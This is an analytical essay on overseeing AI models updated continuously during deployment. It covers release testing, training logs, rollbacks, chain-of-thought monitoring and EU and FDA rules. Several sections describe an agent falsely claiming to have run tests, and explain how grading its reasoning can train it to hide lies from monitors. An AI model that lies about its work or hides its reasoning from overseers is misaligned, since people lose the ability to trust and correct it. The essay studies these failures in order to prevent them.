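Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. At one test every five hours, a 5% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about every four days on average. If the operator runs ten independent tests on each version, about 40% of unchanged versions will set off at least one false alarm, which is one such version every 12 hours or so. Engineers who get false alarms that often may start to ignore the real ones.

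Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would limit one test to about one false alarm every seven months, but the test would need about 32,000 items per version. Repeating a failed test with new items, and blocking the release only if the version fails again, requires less testing. This reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, or about one false alarm every 83 days, but it also reduces the chance of catching a real one-point fall from 80% to 64%.

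An operator who uses the same test items to approve hundreds of checkpoints will approve some that passed by luck, and each of those becomes the starting point for the next update. It makes sense to keep some items out of release decisions and use them only for occasional checks.

Outside evaluators are too slow to approve every version. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that four organisations have agreed to assess OpenAI's work, with access to checkpoints and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Composer could go through more than 500 versions in that time, so outside evaluators of a model updated during deployment would have to assess the release procedure and a sample of versions.

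### Tracing a behaviour to its data

Suppose an agent starts telling users that it has run tests when it hasn't. An operator who has kept the last 50 checkpoints can test the middle one, then the middle one of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This finds the first bad checkpoint in at most six rounds if the change was sudden, but there is no clear first bad checkpoint if the habit grew slightly with every update.

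To find out what went into an update, the operator needs a log that contains:

- each full rollout, with the versions of the weights, standing instructions and tools that produced it
- the probabilities that those weights gave to the tokens in the rollout
- the judge's version, instructions, votes and written reasons, and the final reward
- the account that supplied the feedback
- every update that used the rollout, with the advantage and the trainer's settings
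- each checkpoint's test results, and when users had it

CLaaS can train on one rollout about a dozen times, so its log would have to connect that rollout to a dozen updates.

To prove which samples caused the behaviour, the operator has to repeat the update without the suspected samples and see whether the behaviour still appears, because the log alone can't prove this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published in September 2026, recommends this kind of experiment. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, explains that investigators should look for root causes by removing or resampling parts of the training. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that a company should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model. The fault may have spread to another model if the misaligned one scored its answers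 or wrote its training data.

The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents do, for instance in storage where nobody can change a file once it is written, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Keeping such records can conflict with a user's request to delete a conversation. The operator could encrypt each user's records with a separate key and destroy the key on request, but could then no longer repeat the updates that used those records.

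### What a rollback can undo

Deleting a bad sample from the log doesn't change the weights, and reversing its update later doesn't exactly undo its effect, because every later update was computed from the altered weights. For example, the policy with a single weight z edits a file immediately with probability 0.7, which corresponds to z = 0.85. A false complaint lowers z by 0.15, to 0.70. The next immediate edit gets a score of +1, which raises z to 0.86. Adding back the 0.15 gives 1.01, but z would have been 1.00 without the false complaint.

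The difference is tiny after two updates. But in a real model, billions of weights affect one another, and the false complaint also changes what the agent does next, which changes the rollouts it learns from. The operator therefore has to restore an earlier checkpoint.

Storing the checkpoints is practical for a small model. Saving one every five hours for 30 days produces 144 checkpoints. For a model with seven billion parameters, together they take up about 2 terabytes as full weights or 7 gigabytes as adapters. To resume training exactly, an operator also has to save the trainer's internal state, such as its running averages of past updates.

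The larger drawback of a rollback is that it discards useful learning. If an operator who updates the model every five hours finds a fault after two days, rolling back removes the improvements from about nine versions along with the fault. The operator can train again on the good rollouts from those two days, but they are off-policy for the restored weights, and many came from versions that already had the fault.

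Restoring the weights does not change the agent's saved notes, the emails it has sent or the code it has written. The replay buffer may also still contain the bad samples. If the reward still has the flaw that caused the problem, the restored model can learn the same exploit again, so the operator should stop training before rolling back. The old version also needs a short test before users get it, because a tool may have changed since that version was last in use.

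### Should the judge see the model's reasoning?

Many agents write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act, and this can reveal an intention that the action alone doesn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, so it seems natural to show the judge the reasoning too.

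Because the judge's score changes the weights, a judge that reads the agent's reasoning can train the agent to hide its lies. Suppose an agent sometimes claims falsely that it has run the tests, and admits the lie in its reasoning in half of those cases. A judge that reads the reasoning gives −1 to the lies it can recognise and +1 to the rest. Training then makes the agent less likely to admit a lie, but it may go on lying. If the judge sees only the agent's claim and the user's reply, it gives +1 to the lie whether or not the agent admitted it. Training still encourages lying, but gives the agent no reason to leave the admission out of its reasoning. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and alert a person, who can then correct the reward.

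The Indian Express reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, while OpenAI's monitors do examine it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

It is unclear how much exposure to a judge would do damage. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, graders accidentally saw the models' reasoning. OpenAI argued that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. This case is only limited reassurance, because updating a model during deployment could expose it to such a judge for much longer.

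The rule is hard to apply to some process reward models (PRMs). A PRM for mathematics scores the lines of reasoning, so it would have little to score without them. A PRM for agents can score tool calls and their results instead. Self-distillation can also shape the reasoning directly, because it trains every token. The trainer could exclude the reasoning tokens from that loss, but might lose some of the benefit.

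An operator can also break the rule by accident. If the trainer discards every rollout that the monitor flags, lies whose reasoning looks innocent stay in the data and get +1. Composer's broken tool calls spread through a similar flaw in how training examples were chosen. A safer response is to fix the reward and discard all rollouts from the affected kind of task, whether or not the monitor flagged them. OpenAI has published tests of how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor, and an operator could add them to the fixed tests for each checkpoint.

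### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, if they keep learning after release. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take measures against any such *feedback loop*.

Suppose a screening agent prefers graduates of one university, so recruiters interview and hire more of them. If the agent then learns from the hiring decisions, they will appear to confirm its preference. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such a feedback loop changes the distribution of the data a system receives, so tests on the original data may no longer predict how well it works.

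A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might describe weekly adapter updates, the data they will use and the scores each version must reach. The provider couldn't describe drift in advance, but limits on the scores could catch some of it.

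The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how a regulation of 8 July 2026 changed the Act. Under the new dates in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An ordinary coding assistant would normally fall outside both groups.

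The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices with AI software. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes when it applies to sell a device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one. Some other changes still require a new application.

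Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, an article on an earlier version of the guidance, that the plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their expected impact. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", so manufacturers can treat these details as recommendations.

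### When companies require a new evaluation

AI developers' safety frameworks mainly cover their own most capable models, and the published triggers for safeguards and reviews suit occasional releases better than continuous updates. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach the High level of a dangerous capability, and also during development for models that reach the Critical level. These requirements depend on what a model can do rather than how many updates it has had. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its safety rules. The process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

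OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that California law classes as frontier models or that EU law classes as posing systemic risk. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do. A model on Composer's schedule could go through more than 800 versions in six months. For such a model, the duty to revise after a change in capability would matter more than the six-month review, but it works only if the company's tests detect the change.

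The September guidelines go further by calling for structured safety documentation before OpenAI continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 reports that several senior managers review it and that each can veto the run. But the guidelines apply to training, not deployment, and a model that learns from its users is in both at once. OpenAI also thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. A company could follow both policies by letting only an approved version work with users, then training and testing the next candidate on the recorded rollouts in an isolated system.
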